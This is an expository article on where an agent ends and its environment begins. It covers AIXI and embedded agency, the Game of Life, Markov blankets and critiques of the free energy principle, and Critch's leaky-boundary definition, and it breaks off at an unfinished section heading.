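# Where an agent ends and its environment begins: drawing the boundary of an agent inside physics

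## Why physics does not say where an agent is

In artificial intelligence, economics and philosophy, an agent is something that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and pursues goals. People, animals and robots are the usual examples, while single cells and companies are more disputed. Theories of agents mostly take the agent as given and describe how it should deal with its environment. But an agent is also a physical thing, and a complete physical description of a world contains only states and the rule by which they change. The problem of the agent boundary is to find where an agent ends and its environment begins in such a description, and to justify the answer. Researchers in artificial life, theoretical biology, machine learning and philosophy have worked on this problem but have not agreed on an answer.

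### The border in the standard model

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the usual model in its simplest form. An agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns a perception. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its *policy*, based on all the actions and perceptions so far. Hutter models both the agent and the environment as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One tape carries actions to the environment, another carries perceptions back, and each machine has a work tape that the other cannot access.

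The modeller draws the border between agent and environment before anything happens. The model is also symmetrical, as Hutter points out, so swapping the two machines changes nothing. He breaks the symmetry himself by splitting the perception into an observation and a reward and giving one machine the task of collecting reward. His reason is that humans will eventually take the role of the environment and will want to dictate what is good.

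An agent of this sort, outside its world and joined to it only by fixed input and output channels, is a *dualistic agent*. The purest specimen is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that starts out knowing only that some program computes its environment. At step $k$, with a lifetime of $m$ steps, it picks the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

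The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that, run on a universal machine $U$ and fed the actions $a$, would print exactly these observations $o$ and rewards $r$. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might send and choose the best action at each step. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how the agent learns by elimination, dropping a program once it conflicts with the history so far.

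In AIXI, each possible environment is a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input from outside. No $q$ can contain the process that chooses those actions by maximizing expected reward, because no program can compute AIXI.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, make the same point with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, and her choice of action is one more fact about that world. Since she is smaller than the world, she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, meaning that she is part of the world she acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four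 marks of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of parts similar to those of everything else.

### What fails when the world computes the agent

Alexei's methods break down for Emmy in several cases. Suppose she knows her own workings well enough to be certain that she will not take action $A$. Calculating the expected result of $A$ then requires the probability of an outcome $B$ given $A$, which is $P(B\,\&\,A)/P(A)$, or zero divided by zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes a related problem: AIXI does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI, because such worlds are not computable in the required sense. Hutter himself raises the case of a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stops for good before it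 can learn that batteries matter. His answer is to build in some capacity for self-maintenance beforehand.

Some of this can be fixed. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) think highly of a variant that uses "reflective oracles", which put the agent on the same level of computability as the worlds it considers, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. They also examine the most direct way of removing the border, which is to use one universal distribution to predict actions and percepts together as a single string. Even in a world whose only percept is a copy of the last action, some sequences of actions drive its probability for the correct percepts to zero. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever pick them itself.

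Neither repair bears on where the agent is, because both keep a sequence already sorted into actions and percepts. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further, in two steps. First they move the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment hands back the policy it will actually have, which may be different. One consequence is that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, since for any agent there is a world that pays it nothing and pays everyone else. At this stage a separate, unlimited machine still runs the agent's code. In the second step the environment runs it too, and the value of an agent becomes

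$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's region at time $t$, $\rho$ is the probability that the world produces that content given what came before, $u$ is a utility function, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount on later times. The formula no longer contains actions or observations. The best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length.

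Orseau and Ring give an example set in a grid world, where the agent begins as a square of cells. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside the square, its "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square develops into something that can dodge them. But only the initial square has a definite edge. Orseau and Ring warn that once the interaction starts, the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear", and that $\pi_t$ is then better read as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function depends on. They list "where is the boundary between the agent and its environment?" among the questions their framework allows people to discuss, but do not answer it. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it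 assumes so little. Even with no border in the model, someone still has to specify which bits to watch.

### States, a rule, and nothing else

The grid world is Conway's Game of Life, the standard test case for this subject because its complete physics fits in a few lines. Space is an endless square grid. Each cell is live or dead and has eight neighbours. All cells update together at every tick. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell is dead at the next tick.

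A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells. In one of its phases, it occupies the middle cell of the top row, the right-hand cell of the middle row and all three cells of the bottom row of a three-by-three square. After four ticks the same shape reappears one cell away diagonally, here down and to the right. It then includes only one of the original five cells, and after eight ticks it includes none of them.

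The Game of Life has the form of a physical theory: a set of possible states and a transition rule that takes each state to the next. Neither part contains the word "agent", and the rule is the same at every cell, whether or not a glider is passing. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2017) raises the same problem for our own world. If the laws of physics are the same where there is a human and where there is none, what is the difference that still seems to exist between the two volumes of space? Action raises a further problem, because the transition rule already determines what happens everywhere, or the probabilities if chance plays a part. Nothing inside the world can therefore make anything happen beyond what the rule brings about, as Biehl and Polani (2017) observe in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*.

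Influence in such a world is local. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, and its state two ticks ahead depends only on the cells within two of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses this locality to show when a region of the grid is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary agent exchanging observations and actions with a partly hidden environment. The region must work as an automaton with input, internal and output cells, and its inputs must coincide with the surrounding cells that fix the internal ones. The dualistic picture can therefore be recovered inside an embedded world, but locality alone does not identify which regions are agents, because every finite set of cells, including an empty patch of grid, has a surrounding set that together with it fixes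 its next state.

Information-theoretic definitions of perception and action also presuppose a boundary between agent and environment. Biehl and Polani start from two interacting processes, one labelled the agent's memory and the other its environment. They group together all environment states that have the same influence on the next memory state and call each group a perception. They define actions by grouping memory states according to their influence on the next environment state. This construction adds nothing to the dynamics and works for any two interacting processes, such as a rock and the weather, so being able to define perceptions and actions is no evidence that the boundary was well chosen.

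### Extent, persistence and agency

"Where is the agent?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is about *extent*, or which parts of the world belong to the agent at a given moment. This is not trivial even for the glider. It has five live cells, but Biehl follows an analysis by Randall Beer that also includes a layer of dead cells around them, and the glider's next step depends on those cells being dead.

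Another question is about *persistence*, or which later thing is the same agent. A glider soon leaves all its original cells behind, and an organism replaces its molecules. Many methods pick out interesting structures at each moment separately and then have to match them across moments. Biehl points out that this matching usually fails when similar structures collide or overlap. For example, if two gliders crash and one comes out, it is unclear which of the two it is.

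The last question is what makes the thing an agent and not merely an object. Biehl's working definition of an agent is an entity that exhibits perception, action and goal-directedness and is part of a strictly larger system, but he does not formally define goal-directedness. This question needs separate treatment because a soap bubble passes his test for being one thing, which is that each part makes the other parts more probable, yet nobody considers it an agent. The questions are still partly dependent, because a goal is visible only over a series of actions, and those actions must belong to the same entity over time.

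### Some tools

*Coarse-graining* means grouping many detailed states into one. Ten coins have 1,024 arrangements of heads and tails, but only eleven possible head counts. Whether the current grouped state is enough to predict the next one depends on the dynamics. If each step turns over all ten coins, the count is enough, because $h$ heads always become $10-h$. But when each step turns over only the leftmost coin, the next count also depends on whether that coin shows heads.

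Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no information about the other. Suppose two neighbours who never talk to each other both tend to carry umbrellas when it rains. Seeing one with an umbrella makes it more likely that the other has one, because it suggests rain. But if we already know whether it is raining, seeing one neighbour's umbrella doesn't change the probability that the other has one.

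*Mutual information* measures such dependence in bits, as how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$: $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$, where $H$ is the uncertainty. Two fair coins tossed separately share 0 bits. If the second always lands the same way as the first, they share 1 bit, and if it matches nine times in ten, they share about 0.53 bits. Extra knowledge can also create dependence. For example, someone who learns that two separately tossed coins match can tell how one landed by looking at the other.

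A *causal graph* represents variables as points and direct influences as arrows. For the neighbours, an arrow runs from rain to each umbrella, and none runs between the umbrellas. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows into it. Seeing the first neighbour with an umbrella makes it more likely that the second has one, but giving the first neighbour an umbrella does not. Interventions can therefore distinguish causation from correlation, though "from outside" presupposes a boundary. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches the division between what a model explains and what it takes as given to the division between agent and environment, with each agent partitioning the world in its own way. A world that contains everything has no outside, so anyone who describes an intervention in it must first choose what counts as outside.

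### Seven cases and six positions

It helps to try every proposal on the same things:

- a rock, which may last for ages and has effects (it shades the ground and diverts a stream) but does nothing to keep itself in being
- a candle flame, which holds its shape while gas streams through it, and melts the wax that feeds it
- a thermostat, which holds a room at a temperature that someone else chose
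- a glider, whose physics is completely known
- a bacterium, which many authors count as a minimal agent and others, according to Biehl, reject because it supposedly cannot represent anything
- a termite colony with its mound, where the edge could run around the insect, the colony, or the colony and the building together
- a person with a notebook, some of whose memory is on paper

The notebook has a counterpart in machine learning. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple learning programs to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid, with or without a visible trail marking the shortest path. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action collected more reward with the trail than one with 64 weights did without it. Martin and colleagues count this as memory moved into the program's surroundings. But they treat the program's boundary as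 fixed and measure what lies outside it, so their comparison does not settle whether the trail is part of the agent.

There are six positions on where to draw the line. On the statistical view, the boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables such that the inside and outside are independent once those variables are known. A second group identifies the agent with a pattern in spacetime, such as a glider's whole history, rather than with a fixed set of places. In the theory of *autopoiesis*, the system makes its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane. Others look for self-determination, the degree to which a system's next state depends on its own present state rather than its environment's. Accounts based on leverage and control place the agent where small differences have large effects on outcomes, or where something brings about the same result despite disturbances. Others hold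 that the boundary depends on how the system is described, so observers with different purposes may draw it in different places without any of them being wrong.

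## The boundary as a statistical screen

On the statistical view, the boundary is a Markov blanket, which screens the inside off from the outside. The idea comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wanted to know which variables in a large network matter for estimating a given one. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied it to physical systems such as cells and brains and made it part of a theory of anything that persists.

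### Pearl's blanket

Pearl defined the Markov blanket for a node in a causal graph without loops. It consists of the node's parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows into) and the other parents of those children. Given the values of these variables, the node is independent of every other variable in the graph. The same definition works for a set of nodes.

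*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement in a house, which sets off the alarm. A power surge sometimes sets it off too. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone when they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. The blanket of the movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge doesn't influence the movement, but it is included because it is another possible cause of the alarm. If the alarm is ringing and there was no surge, movement becomes more likely.

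A chain of three bits illustrates the screening. The weather is hot or cold with equal probability, the skin copies the weather correctly with probability 0.9, and the core copies the skin correctly with probability 0.9. The core matches the weather 82% of the time, when both copies succeed (0.81) or both fail (0.01), and the two share about 0.32 bits of mutual information. But if we know the skin is hot, the core is hot with probability 0.9 whatever the weather. Once we know the state of the skin, knowing the weather doesn't help us predict the core, so the skin is the core's Markov blanket. The skin is also the weather's Markov blanket, and the probabilities don't determine which of the two is the inside.

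### Friston's blanket

Friston splits the blanket in two. A physical system then has external states $\psi$, sensory states $s$, active states $a$ and internal states $\lambda$, which change over time according to

$$\dot\psi=f_\psi(\psi,s,a)\qquad \dot s=f_s(\psi,s,a)\qquad \dot a=f_a(s,a,\lambda)\qquad \dot\lambda=f_\lambda(s,a,\lambda)$$

with some random noise added to each. A dot marks a rate of change, and the brackets list everything that rate may depend on. The internal states are missing from the first two brackets and the external states from the last two, so inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. In a bacterium, the receptors might count as sensory states and the motors that turn its flagella as active ones.

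In his 2013 paper *Life as we know it*, Friston set out to show such a partition forming in a simulated "primordial soup". Particles drift through a viscous fluid and affect one another at short range through mechanical and electrochemical forces, though a third exert no electrochemical force. Once the particles had gathered into a blob, Friston recorded which ones affected which electrochemically and treated the result as a causal graph. He took the eight most densely connected particles as internal, traced their parents, children and co-parents to get the blanket, and labelled everything else external. He classed blanket particles with external parents as sensory and the rest as active. On a plot, the blanket surrounds the internal particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the particles are tightly packed and act mainly on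 their neighbours.

### From persistence to inference

The *free energy principle* is the claim that when a system persists behind such a blanket, its internal states look as if they infer the external ones. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) reconstruct the 2013 paper's argument so that readers can see which premise each step needs.

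Persistence here means that the system is assumed to be in a steady state. In the long run, it spends a fixed share of its time in each combination of states, and $p^*(\psi,s,a,\lambda)$ denotes these shares. This assumption excludes a good deal, because an organism that grows, ages and dies does not strictly settle into fixed shares.

Given a steady state, one can rewrite the motion of the whole system as

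$$f=(\Gamma+R)\,\nabla\ln p^*$$

We can picture a landscape in which more probable states lie higher. The matrix $\Gamma$, which measures the noise, moves the system uphill, offsetting the noise's tendency to scatter it. The matrix $R$ also makes the system circulate around the hills at constant height. This assumes that the noise is Gaussian and has no memory, and that both matrices are the same at every state.

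The next step uses the blanket. Since the internal and active states do not depend directly on the external ones, Friston describes their motion in a smaller landscape that leaves out $\psi$. The internal states climb only in the direction of $\lambda$, and the active states only in the direction of $a$. This requires both a blanket and the assumption that no circulation couples these groups with each other or with the remaining states.

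Belief comes in only now. For each internal state, Friston posits a probability distribution over external states, $q(\psi\mid\lambda)$, and defines the *free energy* as

$$F(s,a,\lambda)=-\ln p^*(s,a,\lambda)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[q(\psi\mid\lambda)\,\|\,p^*(\psi\mid s,a,\lambda)\bigr]$$

The first term is the *surprise* of the current state, which is large for states the system rarely occupies. The second term measures how far $q$ is from the actual distribution of external states given everything else. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so free energy is never less than surprise. The step depends on Friston's "free energy lemma", which is that there is always some $q$ for which the internal and active states move downhill in free energy.

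Climbing towards likelier states is now the same motion as descending in free energy, so the second term cannot add any slope. Friston concludes that $q$ equals the actual distribution. One can then read the internal states as encoding a belief about the outside, and the equality as correct Bayesian inference, in which a belief takes full account of the evidence. The active states follow the same slope, so action seems to serve the same end as perception.

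### Steps that do not follow

Biehl and colleagues show that several of these steps fail. Their counterexamples are linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the formula for the motion is exact.

One difficulty is that papers on the principle define the blanket in two ways. Some define it as the pattern of influences in the four equations above, and others as conditional independence in the steady state, which means that at any one moment the internal and external states are independent given the sensory and active ones. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other. Two quantities can influence each other directly and still be independent in the steady state. This happens, for example, when an internal and an external quantity decay towards zero at the same rate under equal noise, and a high internal value raises the external one as strongly as a high external value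 lowers the internal one. In the steady state, their values at any single moment are then independent.

Even when a system satisfies both definitions, its internal states need not move in the way the argument requires. Friston (2019), in *A free energy principle for a particular physics*, rules out the troublesome circulation between inside and outside by assumption. If the four equations also hold, as a later paper from his group assumes, the sensory states can no longer influence the internal states directly, and the active states can no longer directly influence the external ones. The four groups then form a chain in the order external, sensory, active, internal. Biehl and colleagues question whether "sensory" and "active" still fit.

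The free energy lemma is also false at face value, as the three-bit chain shows. When the core is hot, the weather is hot with probability 0.9 if the skin is hot and 0.1 if the skin is cold. A belief $q$ that depends only on the core must be the same in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. Letting $q$ depend on the skin as well makes the lemma true but trivial, because we can then define $q$ as the correct probability. The final inference, from no slope to no difference, is also invalid, because a distance can stay constant without being zero.

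Biehl and colleagues leave open whether these faults can be repaired. Their critique applies to the claim that free-energy-minimizing agents can be identified from the physics, which is the claim that matters for locating a boundary. It does not apply to less ambitious models that assume such an agent from the start.

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examined how many systems meet the requirements. It studied weakly coupled linear systems, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables' current values, plus noise. Only a narrow range of weights satisfied both the blanket condition and the restrictions on circulation. The systems that qualified had no asymmetry between perception and action, which would be very unusual in a living thing.

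Another objection concerns the use of averages. Later versions of the theory attach the belief to the average or most likely internal state for a given state of the blanket. This helps in the chain, because 90% of the cores under a hot skin are hot, which is exactly the probability that the weather is hot. But a single core is just hot or cold. Aguilera and colleagues point out that the derivation treats the motion of the average as the average of the motions. Even in linear systems, these differ unless the system is effectively decoupled from its own history.

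Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, grant that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but reply that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprise and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, examine when a system with few direct connections has a blanket in its steady state. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston's group has also stated some of the missing assumptions in its papers since 2021. These changes make the principle more precise but narrower. If blankets exist only under special conditions, persistence alone does not guarantee that a system has one.

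### One instant or a whole history

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue in *Embracing sensorimotor history* that there is rarely reason to expect the inside and outside to be independent given the boundary's state at a single instant. They often see reason to expect dependence, because the inside keeps traces of earlier sensory states that have since changed.

Extending the chain over several days shows this. Each day the weather stays as it was with probability 0.9, the skin copies that day's weather with probability 0.9, and the core copies the previous day's skin with probability 0.9. The weather never acts on the core directly. If today's skin is hot, the core is hot with probability 0.76 when today's weather is hot, but only 0.24 when it is cold. So today's weather helps us predict the core even when we know today's skin, because the core and today's weather both depend on yesterday's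 weather. If we also know yesterday's skin, the core matches it with probability 0.9, whatever today's skin and weather are.

The same is true of anything with a memory. Someone who has just closed their eyes still knows where the furniture is, so their brain and the room are related in ways that the retina's present state does not explain. Virgo and colleagues conclude that, under mild assumptions, the inside and the outside are independent given the history of the sensory and active states.

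Supporters of the free energy principle have moved in the same direction. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, define blankets over *paths*, the whole course of the variables over time. They grant that a system with the right pattern of influences does not generally have a blanket in its steady state. Defining blankets over paths also removes the assumption that a steady state exists.

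The division into sensory and active states matters because knowing the path of a single blanket variable that responds to both sides can make the two sides dependent. In the same way, the outcomes of two separate coin tosses become dependent once we know that they match. In Beck and Ramstead's general equations, both sides drive the boundary together, so the independence they claim does not follow without some further restriction. It does follow if the sensory and active states are separate and each is driven from only one side.

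Beck and Ramstead also use the blanket to sort objects into types. Two objects are of the same type if the paths of their boundaries have the same statistics, whatever happens inside them. A mechanical and an electronic thermostat are therefore the same type if they respond to the room and drive the heating in the same way. But the statistics of a boundary reflect the outside as much as the inside, so an object's type depends on its environment. A thermostat moved to a draughty house might change type even though its workings stay the same.

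A larger problem is that path blankets are extremely common. In the Game of Life, any patch of the grid can be surrounded by a ring two cells thick. The ring's inner layer never responds directly to anything beyond the ring, and its outer layer never responds directly to the patch. If the patch and the rest of the grid started out independent, the ring's history therefore screens one off from the other, whether the patch contains a glider, half a glider or nothing.

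Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every small element has a blanket at every moment because of how the elements are connected. Many researchers have tried to reduce the number of candidates by requiring a blanket to consist of the same elements over time. Beck and Ramstead find this both too strict and too lax, since it excludes a flame travelling along a fuse but accepts any segment of the fuse. Screening-off can therefore rule out a proposed boundary, but another criterion is needed to choose among the many that remain.

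### Borders in the model and borders in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues have a more basic objection. They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are features of a model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be physical borders, and they argue that the literature conflates the two. Blankets began as features of a model, like contour lines, which appear on a map but not on the ground. One of their examples is a 2018 paper in which Allen and Friston first say that a boundary can be described as a Markov blanket, then on the next page treat the blanket as the boundary that a system must conserve in order to exist.

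They find the same shift from the model to the thing modelled in Friston's primordial soup simulation. In his table, Friston recorded only the electrochemical forces and left out the mechanical ones without saying why. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different table, yet he used the result to label the particles themselves.

Bruineberg and colleagues also show that a blanket can include things that nobody would count as part of an agent or its senses. In the knee-jerk reflex, neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick. A tap from a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can set them off. If the brain's command is the internal state, the activity of the spinal neurons is its child, and the hammer is the other parent of that activity. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's blanket, and on Friston's scheme it is a sensory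 state. The same problem arises if the border moves outwards so that the spinal neurons are the internal state. The blanket then includes the movement of the leg, and also a kick from a third person, because that kick could also move the leg.

The blanket depends on how finely the modeller describes the causes. The hammer actually strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and in a model with all these steps the signal would replace the hammer in the blanket. The same is true of the weather chain. If we add a nerve between skin and core, the core's blanket is the nerve, and the skin is outside it. If we leave out the skin, the blanket is the weather. Each model can be accurate at its own level of detail. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who doubts that there is a natural place to stop, because some cause always lies closer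 to the brain, down to the ions at the last gate.

Bruineberg and colleagues consider three ways of defending the physical use of blankets. A literalist holds that the world is a network of the kind the mathematics describes. A realist holds that blankets represent real borders without being identical to them. An instrumentalist holds only that it is useful to model the world as such a network, which they think is less problematic but also less interesting. In an earlier draft, they present the choice as a dilemma. Either the blanket remains a tool with no metaphysical consequences, or its users add metaphysical premises and their conclusions depend mostly on those premises.

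The published commentaries differ. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but prefer a continuum from instrumental to physical readings. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend a realist reading against the charge. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues and argues that Friston blankets, even if accepted, would not do what the theory needs. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) connects the dispute to the difference between observing and intervening. On this view, a thinking being needs some representation of where it ends to work out what its own actions cause, and the blanket depends on the observer.

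The realists have a point, because when a model with a blanket works well, something in the world usually explains why, as a membrane explains why the chemistry on its two sides differs. The philosopher Andy Clark takes roughly this view, but he adds that such boundaries can often change and that a system can have several at once. This is a large concession, because someone who wants to know where a particular agent ends still has to choose among them.

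### Finding the blanket in data

Beck and Ramstead propose using Occam's razor to choose the division into objects that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. They acknowledge that this criterion comes from outside the free energy principle. They also needed a shortcut, because even blankets that stay still are computationally hard to find, and the number of candidates grows rapidly as a system gets more parts.

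Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time, such as the motions of balls or the temperature at points along a fuse. At each moment it labels every element as environment, boundary or object. Three small groups of hidden variables, $s$, $b$ and $z$, summarise the environment, the boundary and the object, and the measurements of an element depend only on the group that matches its label. From one step to the next, the hidden variables follow a linear rule:

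$$\begin{pmatrix}s'\\b'\\z'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{ss}&A_{sb}&0\\A_{bs}&A_{bb}&A_{bz}\\0&A_{zb}&A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}s\\b\\z\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}$$

Because of the two zeros, the environment and the object cannot affect each other directly. Similarly, an element labeled environment must be labeled boundary before it can be labeled object. Since labels can change, the elements that make up an object can change over time.

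To fit the model, the algorithm uses its current estimate of the hidden variables to work out the probable labels of each element. It then uses those labels to improve the estimate, updates the numbers in the rule and repeats. The fitting is Bayesian, so it applies Occam's razor by penalising complexity that the data do not justify. Different runs can end with different labels, so Beck and Ramstead ran the fit at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the best score.

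They tried the new algorithm on four simulated systems, including Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks out a ball at the other. An older method, which uses the forces to look for a fixed blanket, always found a single object centred on the middle ball, however the balls were moving. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that briefly gained speed in a collision, so most of the time no ball belonged to it. In the next most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, with the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead note that people see the cradle in both of these ways. This is encouraging if the aim is to match human perception, but it also means that the same toy has two good partitions.

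The burning fuse was a better test, because critics had often cited flames as something without a Markov blanket. The algorithm received the fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along the fuse, in 200 simulated burns. It labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back as the boundary. In one burn the flame went out partway, and the object disappeared too. Some runs gave less sensible answers, such as treating the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these had lower scores. The hidden variables for the environment tracked the position of the flame best, while those for the object mostly tracked the release of heat, which fits poorly with the idea that the inside represents the outside.

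In the Lorenz system, a single point moves chaotically, circling in one region for a while before crossing to another. The algorithm labeled the point "object" in the left region, "environment" in the right region and "boundary" while it crossed. Beck and Ramstead suggest that these labels mark a change of phase. They cannot mark where a thing ends in space, because there is only one point.

The last system, Particle Lenia, consists of particles that attract and repel one another and gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane grew rotating arms, the algorithm labeled it a different object. The labels therefore separate stages of the cell's development as well as its parts,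 so they don't settle whether the later membrane is the same one as before. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching between objects as the cell pulsed.

Before running the algorithm, Beck and Ramstead had to choose what to measure, how many objects to allow, how many hidden variables to give each group and how many different roles the elements with one label could play. For the fuse, they used four hidden variables per group and 12 roles in all. They also assumed that the dynamics are linear, so the model treats any nonlinearity as noise, and that label changes don't depend on the state of the boundary. They warn that these two assumptions make the fitted models unreliable for prediction. This limitation is awkward because they judge labels by how much they help to predict. They plan to address it with models that switch between several linear rules.

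Beck and Ramstead are closer to the instrumentalists on the status of objects than much of the earlier literature is. They think "proton" is a good label because it makes observations less surprising, and they do not claim that labelled objects have any special metaphysical significance. This answers part of the complaint about maps and mountains, but which objects are identified still depends on the model, because the simplest descriptions of two sets of measurements may pick out different objects.

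The method also does not look for agents. In a model with one object, the labels "object" and "environment" could be swapped without changing anything, much like the two machines in Hutter's model. Having a simple description also does not show that an object perceives, acts or has goals. The algorithm found objects in a burning fuse and a desk toy with the same procedure it applied to the simulated cell.

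## A leaky boundary that the system keeps up by its own decisions

Almost anything has a statistical screen of some kind, whereas the boundaries of living things all leak. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, allows for leakage and adds a condition on what the system does. His definition of a living system has four parts:

- (a) It belongs to the world and is made from some of the world's features.
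- (b) It has a boundary that keeps its interior, which Critch calls the *viscera*, more or less out of direct causal contact with everything else.
- (c) Some features of the boundary are active and carry influence outward, while others are passive and carry it inward.
- (d) The viscera and the boundary jointly make decisions that perpetuate all four of these properties.

Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic, even when they seem to have preferences. He thinks the combination of a leaky boundary and decisions that maintain it is worth defining because systems that decide in ways that sustain themselves last longer and so are more common.

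### Splitting the state of the world

Critch starts from the complete state of the world at time $t$, written $W_t$, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. He then rewrites the state as four variables:

$$W_t \;\leftrightarrow\; (V_t, A_t, P_t, E_t)$$

$V$ is the viscera, $A$ is the active boundary, $P$ is the passive boundary and $E$ is the environment. Each state of the world corresponds to exactly one combination of the four, so the rewriting loses no information and counts nothing twice. In a bacterium, $V$ might be the chemistry inside the cell, $A$ the motors of the flagella and $P$ the receptors. $E$ would be the rest of the universe in full detail.

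With a perfect boundary, the environment would not directly influence the next state of the viscera or the active boundary, and the viscera would not directly influence the next state of the passive boundary or the environment. Friston leaves these four influences out of his equations. Critch expects all four to be present to some degree in real systems, and measures their strength.

### Measuring the leak

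*Infiltration* is information that gets in without passing through the passive boundary, and *exfiltration* is information that gets out without passing through the active one:

$$\mathrm{Infil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\bigl((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\bigr)$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t\ge 0}\; I\bigl((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\bigr)$$

The first formula measures how much the present environment helps predict the system's next state once we know the system's present state. The second does the same in the other direction. "Agg" stands for any way of combining the steps into one number, such as the average or the maximum. The choice matters for rare leaks. If one bit leaks in once in a thousand steps, the average is 0.001 bits but the maximum is 1 bit.

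Suppose $P$ and $E$ are independent fair bits. At each step the viscera copy $P$ with probability 0.9 and $E$ with probability 0.1, and the active boundary never changes. Take the case $P=0$, since the case $P=1$ is its mirror image. If we don't know $E$, the next $V$ is 1 with probability $0.5\times0.1=0.05$, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.286 bits. If we know that $E=0$, the next $V$ is certain to be 0. If we know that $E=1$, the next $V$ is 1 with probability 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.469 bits. The infiltration per step is therefore

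$$0.286-\tfrac12(0+0.469)\approx 0.05\text{ bits}$$

By comparison, the viscera receive about 0.71 bits per step through the passive boundary.

These measures also handle memory better than a screen at a single instant does. In the weather example that ran over several days, the core copied the previous day's skin, and today's weather helped us predict today's core even when we knew today's skin. Critch's measures are both zero in that example, because tomorrow's core depends only on today's skin and some noise, so today's weather adds nothing, and the core has no effect on the skin or the weather. Information about the outside that is already stored inside does not count as a leak, because the formula takes the inside's present state as known.

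### Decisions that keep the decision-maker going

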